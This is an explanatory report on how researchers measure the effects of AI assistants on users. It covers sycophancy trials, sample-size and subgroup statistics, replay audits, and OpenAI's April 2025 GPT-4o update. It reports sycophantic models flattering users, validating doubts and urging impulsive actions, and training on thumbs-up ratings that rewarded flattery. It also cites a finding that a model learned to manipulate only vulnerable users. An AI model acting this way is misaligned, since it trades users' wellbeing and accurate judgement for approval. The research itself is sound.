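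The size of the effects is harder to interpret, because the experiments had no neutral version. In the live experiment, the sycophantic model was told to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other model was told to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). The gap of 1.03 points could mean that flattery raised people's opinion of themselves, that criticism lowered it, or some of each. The researchers left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

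*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

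Knowing more about the source of a reply may not protect people from its influence. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but sycophancy changed their judgement about as much in both cases. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for three kinds of label, which changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. So asking users whether they trust an assistant, or think it flatters them, is a poor way to measure its influence.

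### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, added a neutral version and ran the experiment for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group with no AI task. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Because GPT-4o tends to agree with people anyway, the researchers used a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral version's replies.

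Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. They still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, so it is evidence that sycophancy makes people more willing to rely on an assistant, but not that this reliance grows over three weeks.

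The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7 against 5.70), though it spent no less time with others. One possible explanation is that friends seem less understanding when compared with an assistant that always seems to understand. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. However, the trial's satisfaction measure was exploratory. The group without an AI also did not answer the weekly surveys, so the trial can't show whether the sycophantic version lowered satisfaction or the neutral version raised it.

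Of the trial's four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility, on feeling understood by other people, or on whether participants rated themselves above the average person. Rathje and colleagues did find an effect on these self-ratings after brief political conversations.

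People who had talked to the sycophantic version were more certain of their views than those who had talked to the challenging version, but not significantly more certain than those who had talked to the neutral one. So when an experiment compares agreement with disagreement, part of the effect may come from disagreement making people less sure. Rathje and colleagues did find that agreement raised certainty, so the topic may matter too. A chatbot that supplies new arguments for a political position gives people more reason to feel sure than one that approves of a decision they have already made.

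### From the trial to the product

These experiments can show that a behaviour can change people. Estimating a deployed assistant's effect also requires knowing how much the assistant shows the behaviour and how people use it.

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B because they needed a model whose internals they could alter, but it was much smaller than the leading systems even at the time. The sycophancy experiments tested GPT-4o, which millions of people had used, but gave it special instructions. Both models are now far behind the leading assistants. A more capable assistant could have larger effects if it is better at making people feel understood, or smaller effects if it is better at noticing when agreement would hurt them.

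Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Their critical model didn't match any commercial model, so the experiment estimates the effect of replacing a typical product with an unusually harsh one. Adding a group that uses the unaltered product would help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) included such a group, comparing an unmodified GPT model with versions that confirmed or challenged people's guesses about a hidden rule.

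Differences between versions of a product are also likely to be smaller than those in a trial. Kirk and colleagues' warm settings average 0.75 and their cold ones −0.75, so the rise of 5.83 points in the wish for companionship belongs to a change of 1.5 in λ. If the relationship were a straight line, an update that moved an assistant from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the wish by only

5.83 × 0.2 / 1.5 ≈ 0.8 points.

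The true relationship is curved, so this is only a rough guide. Still, an effect that is clear in a 2,000-person trial of extremes could go undetected in a comparison of two releases with the same number of people.

Limited exposure, by contrast, may have made the effects smaller than they would be for heavy users. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes over a month, which a heavy user can exceed in two evenings. Ibrahim and colleagues also wiped the chat history after each conversation, whereas many products remember their users. Wiping the history may matter less than one would expect, since memory had little effect on most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial. However, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, which may have made the effects larger than in everyday use, since most people also use assistants for many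 other things.

People in a paid trial keep coming back after they get bored because they want the money, so researchers can track their enjoyment as it falls. In a product, some bored users would leave, and those who remained would look more attached even if the assistant had changed nobody. Payment also fixed how often people talked to the model, so the month-long trial could not show whether those who reported wanting the model more would have used it more.

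The participants came from the general population. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were larger in people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI advice. But few people in such samples are in a mental health crisis, and detecting uncommon harms takes a much larger study.

### Did people prefer the version that changed them?

Participants generally preferred the sycophantic assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher and their own likelihood of returning 13% higher. Participants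 in Rathje and colleagues' experiments also preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

Kirk and colleagues argue that training on ratings from single conversations overestimates how much people will like a relationship-seeking assistant in the long run. Their data support this, since the advantage in engagement shrank by 62% over the month. But a company that waited four weeks before collecting ratings would still have found the warmer models ahead.

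If people prefer the version that changes them, training may favour that version, but not necessarily because of the change. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts accounted for the chatbots' effect on how extreme and certain people's views became, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If ratings follow enjoyment, training on them would reward validation, and any hardening of opinion from the accompanying facts would be incidental influence.

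Reliance may be different. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift towards seeking advice from the AI, helpfulness for 48% and good mood for 34%. The shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%, and the researchers did not randomly assign any of the three. But if an assistant that makes people feel understood also leads them to bring it problems they would have taken to a friend, they will open it more often. A company that selects versions for return visits would then directly favour those that cause this change in users.

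## Study size and effects that averages hide

Even if an assistant has no effect, two randomly chosen groups of users will differ a little in average loneliness by chance. These differences shrink as the groups grow, so distinguishing a small effect from chance takes a large trial.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has n people in each group, and d is the true effect in standard deviations. If researchers could repeat the trial many times, the difference between the two averages would vary around d with a standard error of √(2/n). By convention, they call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by luck in 5% of trials when there is no effect. They also usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result when the effect is real. In 80% of trials, the estimate will be no more than 0.84 standard errors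 below the true effect. The true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero:

d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, recommended rounding 15.7 up to 16 and memorising the sample-size formula. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

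| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01 | about 157,000 |

The French trial of personal conversations had 12,365 participants in two groups, about enough to detect an effect of 0.05 if nearly everyone finished. Cheng and colleagues recruited 800 people for their live experiment on quarrels, aiming to detect an effect of 0.1, but two groups of 400 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 or larger. The effects they found were large enough that this didn't matter.

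Zhao and colleagues planned their abstention trial to detect an effect of 0.3 and found one of 0.10. Repeated surveys made the trial more precise than the formula implies, but the standard error was still about 0.045, so an estimate had to be at least 0.088 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate would have overstated it by at least three-quarters. Significant results from small trials tend to be exaggerated for this reason.

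### What a first measurement saves

People who are lonely at the end of a trial were often lonely at the start. If the first and last scores have a correlation of ρ, adjusting for the first removes a share ρ² of the variation in the last, and the number of people needed falls to 1 − ρ² of what it was. With a correlation of 0.8, that is

1 − 0.8² = 0.36,

or 36%. A trial that needed 6,300 people in each group now needs about 2,300. This adjustment doesn't have the problem that adjusting for minutes of use had in the ChatGPT trial, because the treatment cannot have affected an answer that people gave before it began.

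A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic, however. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, which reduces the required sample by only 25%. The correlations were lower when more time passed between measurements. Unreliable questions also lower correlations. If a question has a reliability of 0.5, two sets of answers to it should correlate at about 0.5 at most, even if nobody changes.

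The reduction in sample size also depends on the analysis. If researchers simply subtract each person's first score from the last, the multiplier is 2 − 2ρ. That is 0.4 when the correlation is 0.8, but 1 when the correlation is 0.5, which is typical for a trial, so a typical trial that uses subtraction needs just as many participants.

### An effect on one user in fifty

A treatment that affects nearly everyone slightly can have the same average effect as one that affects a few people a great deal, as *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) points out. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) gives the example of a vaccine whose severe reactions in a small share of people can matter to a decision even if its average effect is good.

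Suppose an assistant raises loneliness by half a standard deviation in 2% of its users and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.01,

so a trial would need 157,000 people in each group. One the size of the French trial would have about a 9% chance of a significant result, barely more than the 5% it would have if the assistant affected nobody.

Such a trial would include enough affected users, about 124 in each group, but it would miss the effect because researchers could not tell them apart from everyone else. If researchers could identify vulnerable users beforehand, they would need only 63 in each group, although they would have to screen about 6,300 people to find them.

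Real screening would be less accurate. If a questionnaire flagged 10% of users and caught four-fifths of the vulnerable ones, only 16% of the flagged users would be vulnerable. The average effect among them would be 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08, and the trial would need about 2,450 people in each group, still far fewer than 157,000.

An effect this concentrated is plausible, since Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to manipulate only vulnerable users, even when those users were 2% of a simulated population.

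### Looking for an affected minority

Effects can differ in direction as well as size. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little difference for the rest. The paper suggests that an assistant might help one user reflect on a worry but encourage another to keep seeking reassurance. These two effects could cancel out in an average across users.

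Researchers who test enough subgroups will probably find one that seems to have been harmed, even if nobody was. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers should therefore decide which users they consider vulnerable before they see the results. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) did this for the French trial in *Pre-Analysis Plan*. They listed initial loneliness, remote work, gender, age and relationship status, and fixed the score that would divide lonelier participants from the others.

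Detecting a difference in effect between subgroups takes more participants than detecting an average effect of the same size, even when the comparison is planned. If half the participants are lonely, the estimated difference between the effect on them and the effect on the rest has twice the standard error of the estimated overall effect. A trial that can detect an average effect as small as 0.05 can therefore detect a difference between the two halves only if it is at least 0.10.

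Researchers also have to correct for the number of tests they run. The simplest way is to divide the 5% threshold by that number, so each of 20 tests has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This raises the 15.7 in the formula to about 30 and nearly doubles the required size of the trial. Fréget and colleagues planned to use a less wasteful method, the Romano–Wolf procedure, which uses resampling to account for how answers about loneliness, mood and life satisfaction tend to be correlated. For most of their outcomes, Zhao and colleagues used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows some false findings but limits their expected share of the findings reported.

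Researchers can also test whether an assistant affected some users without specifying in advance which ones. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this in a randomized trial. To test the claim that an assistant raised nobody's loneliness by more than 5 points, researchers subtract 5 from every score in the group that used it. If the claim is true, none of the adjusted scores is higher than it would have been without the assistant. A computer then randomly reshuffles people between the groups thousands of times and counts how often this produces a gap as large as the one that remains. If it rarely does, the assistant probably raised at least one person's loneliness by more than 5 points.

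An extension of the method estimates the minimum number of people affected by more than any chosen amount. Researchers can examine many such amounts without a further correction for the number examined. Caughey and colleagues applied it to chromosome damage in 40 people, half of whom had been exposed to benzene. Treating exposure as random, they could be 90% confident that benzene would harm at least 15 of the 40, and would harm at least 9 of the 40 by 5 or more on the study's scale. The method doesn't identify which people would be harmed.

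The best test depends on how strongly the minority reacts. *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007) discusses tests that give most of their weight to the highest scores, and that are much more powerful than conventional rank tests when a small fraction of people react dramatically. A simple test of this kind counts the people who score more than two standard deviations above the original average, normally about 2.3%. If scores follow a bell curve and the assistant affects 2% of users, the approximate numbers needed are:

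| Effect on the affected 2%, in standard deviations | People per group, comparing averages | People per group, counting very high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 157,000 | 460,000 |
| 1.5 | 17,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 4,400 | 1,800 |

Counting high scores works better for drastic effects than for moderate ones. A rise of half a standard deviation leaves most affected people well inside the normal range, so no test of the whole distribution can easily find them. Moderate harm to a few users is therefore hard to detect without knowing beforehand who is at risk.

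### People who leave

Dropout can completely hide harm that is concentrated in a few participants. If a trial loses a fifth of its participants, as the abstention trial did, the dropouts could include all of the 2% whom the assistant harmed.

Zhao and colleagues handled missing answers with a statistical model that assumes people who left the trial would have gone on to answer much like those who stayed and whose earlier answers were similar. This would be false if people left because they had just begun to feel worse, and the trial's data cannot show whether they did.

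Fréget and colleagues planned to calculate Lee bounds, which show how much dropout could matter in the worst case. In the abstention trial, more of the fourteen-day group finished, so researchers would equalise the shares by discarding 13.5% of that group's finishers. They would report one estimate without the finishers who had the best outcomes and another without those who had the worst. Removing that much from one end of a bell curve moves its average by about 0.25 standard deviations, or 0.15 after adjusting for a first measurement that has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one. Either shift is larger than the estimated effect of 0.10. The worst case is unlikely, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the people who left. Researchers can learn more by randomly selecting some of those people and trying hard to get their final answers.

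### What a null result shows

"No significant effect" means only that the estimate was too close to zero to rule out chance. In the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, even an estimate of exactly zero would have had a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.32, which is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm.

In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that sycophancy changed how well participants felt other people understood them by −0.08 standard deviations. This effect was not significant (p = 0.295), and the implied 90% confidence interval is about −0.21 to 0.05. They also found a significant fall of 0.20 in satisfaction with social interactions. Because the interval includes a fall of that size, the results do not show that sycophancy affected satisfaction but not feeling understood.

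To show that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to choose the smallest effect that would matter, which sets a limit in each direction. In an equivalence test (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*), they then run two one-sided tests, one to reject effects at or above the positive limit and the other to reject effects at or below the negative limit. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

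Suppose the smallest effect of interest is 0.10. These are three possible results from invented trials:

| People per group | Estimate | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | −0.14 to 0.18 | No effect found, but one of 0.10 is still possible |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 | No effect found, and none as large as 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | An effect found, but smaller than 0.10 |

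Excluding an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one. If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires about 17.1 / d² people in each group, where d is now the smallest effect of interest. Excluding effects of 0.05 or more therefore takes roughly 6,900 people per group.

The limit should come from what matters to people. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale. Researchers use a limit of 9 millimetres because patients whose scores improve by that much say they feel slightly better. Studies of assistants could ask users how large a change in loneliness they would notice. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found no such basis, so it used a conventional limit of 0.10. Researchers have to choose the limit before they see the data, because afterwards they could pick one just wide enough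 for the test to succeed.

An equivalence test on an average can miss a large effect on a small minority of users. In the second invented trial, the upper end of the interval is about 0.053 standard deviations. If only 2% of users were affected, their loneliness could have risen by 0.053 / 0.02, or more than 2.6 standard deviations, without contradicting that result. Counting very high scores would probably reveal an effect that large, but the count and the equivalence test would probably both miss a rise of half a standard deviation in the same users.

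### Tiny averages and a billion users

A company can't dismiss an effect just because its average is small, since a popular assistant may have a billion users. If every user's loneliness rose by 0.01 standard deviations, the change would be trivial for any one person, but about 540,000 more people would score at least two standard deviations above the original average. If the same average effect came from a rise of 0.5 standard deviations in 2% of users, 20 million people would be noticeably lonelier, and the number above that threshold would rise by about 880,000.

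An estimated effect of 0.01 standard deviations may reflect a flaw in the study. A larger trial reduces random error but not bias. Suppose loneliness has a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, so that 0.01 standard deviations is a quarter of a point. If a demand effect leads one participant in a hundred to answer 25 points higher, the average rises by a quarter of a point. With 157,000 people in each group, a false effect of this size would be statistically significant about as often as a real one.

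Researchers can check for some of these biases. If the pre-trial answers of the people who finished already differed between groups by 0.01 standard deviations, dropout may well have caused the difference at the end. Researchers can also keep participants from knowing which version they have, and use records of behaviour alongside questionnaires. But it is hard to rule out every bias of a quarter of a point. A bias that small would hardly matter in a trial restricted to vulnerable users, where the effect is 0.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points.

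## Comparing one model version with the next

In most of these trials, researchers altered an assistant for the experiment. Companies alter their assistants with every update, so researchers can also study a real product by comparing its versions. In a replay audit, they send the same conversations to each version and score the replies. Or they can track users before and after they get a new version, and check whether those users change more than similar users who stay on the old one.

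A replay audit measures the assistant's behaviour by sending the same messages to every version. If B(v) is the average flattery score of version v's replies, the audit estimates B(new) − B(old). Self-selection cannot distort this estimate because the messages are identical. But the audit involves no users, so estimating the difference in user outcomes, Y(new) − Y(old), also requires a trial that links the behaviour to changes in people.

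### Replaying conversations

Kirk and colleagues ran both an audit and a trial. For the audit, they sent 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). In their steering experiments, one unit of λ was worth 2.39 points, so a year's rise corresponds to about 0.4 units. The trial's rise of 5.83 points in people's interest in AI companionship came from a difference of 1.5 units, so a year of this trend would add very roughly

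5.83 × 0.4 / 1.5 ≈ 1.6 points.

The calculation assumes a straight line, and it also assumes that other models affect people as the steered one did. Each model counts once in the trend, however many people use it. The trend covers many developers, so it could rise because the mix of developers changed, even if no company's assistant became warmer.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, two versions of one product. They had another language model, Kimi K2, play a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. It held 20-turn conversations with each model, starting from 14 openings. Research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and referring the user to outside help.

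The team ran each conversation in two settings. In one, research assistants copied messages by hand into the ChatGPT website. In the other, a program sent them through the API, the interface that lets programmers use a model from their own code. Most researchers test models through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, and OpenAI offers API models that are meant to match the ones in ChatGPT.

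On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it did on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. An audit that used only the API would therefore have found a ratio of roughly six or more between the versions. GPT-4o also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API.

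The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, a test with the same 14 openings found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from GPT-5. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues found the reverse. The API model name was the same in both tests, so it gave no sign of a change, but OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, which may explain the reversal.

These ratios are rough because each setting had only 14 conversations. The two human graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for overall harmful and helpful behaviour. The researchers found that GPT-5 behaved better on the website whichever grader they used.

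A simulated user responds to whatever the assistant has just said, so conversations with different model versions diverge. If GPT-4o encourages a delusion in the second turn, the simulated user may sound more deluded in the third, and some of the later difference between versions would then come from the simulated user. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, avoided this by writing all the user's messages in advance, though a scripted message may not fit the reply before it.

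When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that the newer models had lost its empathy. To test this complaint, Keeman and Keeman ran 14 emotionally difficult conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
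| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not significant (p = 0.115). Assuming the 70 conversations per model are independent, the 90% confidence interval for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini is about −0.09 to 0.29 points, so a noticeable fall on this measure is unlikely. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional.

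This does not show the users were wrong. Keeman and Keeman tested small models through the API, not the GPT-5 model that had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. They also instructed every model to be warm, which could hide differences in the models' default warmth. And users may have said "empathy" when they missed something else. People who had relationships with GPT-4o told other researchers that they missed its humour and spontaneity, which the scores did not cover.

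An assistant's replies vary from one run to the next even without an update, so researchers have to repeat a test many times to tell a new version from this variation. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations, through their ordinary chat interfaces, to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 and to rate 15 possible reforms. Vasilyev ran this test twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026.

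On 27 September, the chatbot of the French company Mistral changed abruptly. Its ratings of presidential actions moved closer to zero, from an average distance of 3.20 points to 2.50. Its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its comments became about three times as long. Its confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it. Mistral wrote in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a new system in phases, but did not give a date for each account. The main signs in the chat window were that "incognito" mode had a new name and, a day later, that the option to make the model think for longer had disappeared.

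Vasilyev also found unannounced changes. On five of the seven days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 became much more neutral. At one setting, the share of actions it rated as having no effect rose from 0.3% to 8.0%. The model returned to normal on the day of the release, and Vasilyev could not find the cause of the change. Anyone who surveyed Opus users that week would have been studying an assistant that behaved differently from the one those users had two weeks earlier.

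### Following users across a release

To find out whether an update changed people, a company can keep a holdout group, meaning users whom chance keeps on the old version while others receive the new one. Suppose both groups rate their confidence in their own plans at 50 out of 100 before the update. Three months later, the updated users average 56 and the holdout group averages 53. The estimated effect of the update is

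(56 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 3 points.

Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences. The holdout group's rise of 3 points estimates how much the updated users would have risen anyway.

The calculation relies on the assumption that, without the update, the updated users would have changed by the same average amount as the holdout group. If the holdout group was chosen at random, this is true except for chance differences between the groups. Comparing 56 with 53 would then be enough, and the earlier answers mainly reduce noise.

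The assumption is much less safe when the company chooses who gets the update. Suppose it updates paying subscribers first, and many of them are starting businesses that happen to be going well. Their scores might have risen by 5 points even on the old version. The true effect of the update would then be 1 point, but the calculation would still give 3. Researchers can check whether the two groups' scores rose and fell together in the months before the update. If they did, the assumption is more believable, although something else could have started affecting only the subscribers when the update was released.

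Holdout groups can be small compared with the number of users. When nearly everyone receives the update, almost all the random error comes from the holdout group, and detecting an effect of d standard deviations with 80% power takes about

n = 2.80² / d² ≈ 7.8 / d²

people in it. An effect of 0.01 takes about 78,000, which is 0.01% of a product with 800 million users. But those people must also answer questions about themselves. If one in ten agrees, the company needs a holdout group of 780,000, and the people who answer may not be typical.

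A company could also keep the same people on an old version through several releases. If ten updates each raise loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations, comparing each version with the one before it requires 78,000 people every time. Comparing the first version with the last requires only about 780, because the combined effect is 0.10. But the people kept on the old version would miss a year of improvements, including safety fixes, and some would probably notice and switch to a competitor.

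Ordinary release tests already assign users at random, as a holdout study requires, but they usually end within weeks and measure how users respond to the product. Such tests can miss problems, as OpenAI's best-known failure shows.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined changes involving memory, fresher data and better use of user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

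*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the final version of a model. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

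The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In OpenAI's somewhat different account, some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing.

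According to both accounts, OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and it gave users' favourable reactions more weight than the testers' doubts when it decided to release the update. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the update was a failure. That night it changed the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

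In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it said it believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

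If the employees described the A/B test correctly, it is good evidence that HH caused people to return more often, because it assigned users to HH at random. But OpenAI gave no figures for the test, and people could have returned more often because they found HH more useful, enjoyed the praise or had become more dependent on it. OpenAI lists ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use as the metrics for its A/B tests, and none of these shows whether users became surer of a bad idea or angrier with a friend.

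The episode is stronger evidence about how the flattery arose. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, saw more flattery, and then chose the candidate model that users liked, so the release test favoured user approval just as the training had. But the company changed several things at once and only estimated how much the ratings contributed. Users may also have rewarded the flattery because they enjoyed reading it, without any change in their beliefs or preferences.

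A before-and-after survey around the rollback would have been hard to run and to interpret. Most users had HH for only about four days, so the questionnaires would have had to be running already. The restored version, from late March, also flattered users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version. The survey would therefore have shown only how the effects of very strong flattery differ from those of strong flattery.

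### OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI has since begun to publish a score for how each version handles users who may be too attached to it. The test uses difficult conversations, and a language model checks whether each reply breaks the company's rules on encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence. A score of 1 means no reply broke the rules. OpenAI first reported results in October 2025, in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and published more with GPT-5.1 about two weeks later.

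| Version | Score published in October 2025 | Score published in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | | 0.785 |

The August version scored 0.18 higher in November than in October, so either the testing or scoring method must have changed, or results vary a lot between runs. Scores are therefore comparable only within a column.

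The improvement from August to October is large in each column. Some of it may come from how OpenAI built the test, which uses cases that its existing models had handled badly. A new version that handled just as many cases badly, but different ones, would do better on this test. But this selection effect is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.507 to 0.976, and Kirgis and colleagues found a change in the same direction between August and October with a different set of conversations.

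With GPT-5.1 Instant, the share of replies that broke the rules then rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares such results with measurements from live conversations during A/B tests. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the live data also suggested a decline in performance since October, but with low statistical confidence because undesired replies were very rare and the tests were small. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult conversations but better in live use, with high statistical confidence. A replay audit built from extreme cases can therefore be wrong about whether a new version does better or worse in ordinary use.

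Later figures are harder to compare across versions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, it ran the same tests on GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 Instant, which is the right way to compare versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in the main GPT-5.5 model on the measures of mental health and emotional reliance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18. OpenAI also warned against comparing the new results with scores from earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations change over time.

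Outsiders cannot repeat the tests. When GPT-5.1 came out, the software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI revealed very little about the tests beyond the names of the categories. The scores also don't measure dependence in users. They count replies that break a rule, and a user could come to rely on an assistant as their only company in the evening even if it followed every rule.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

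On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with little warning. After many users protested, the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then retired it in early 2026. The switch resembles a natural experiment because it happened on a known date and without users' permission, but it left no holdout group. Researchers outside OpenAI also had no questionnaires from before the change, so they turned to forum posts.

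Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They scored the emotional tone of the words and calculated a daily average. They then used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the days before an event and another to the days after it. If M(t) is the forum's average tone on day t, and the release comes on day T, then

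M(t) = a + b × t + D × [c + s × (t − T)] + error,

where D is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The value of c shows how far the tone jumped on the day of the release, and s shows how much its slope changed.

The pleasantness of the language changed only slightly when GPT-5 arrived, but its trend reversed. It had been rising by 0.00017 a day, and afterwards it fell by 0.00033 a day. Language that expressed a sense of control followed a similar pattern.

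A gradual decline is hard to attribute to an event on a single day. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's safeguards several times that autumn, and outsiders came to the forum to mock its members. The study has no comparison series, such as posts from a forum for users of an assistant that did not change, to show what would have happened without GPT-5. The two periods may also contain different kinds of posts. The researchers collected up to 1,000 of the forum's highest-rated posts and up to 1,000 of its newest, then looked for others by the same users, and the newest posts probably came mostly from after the release.

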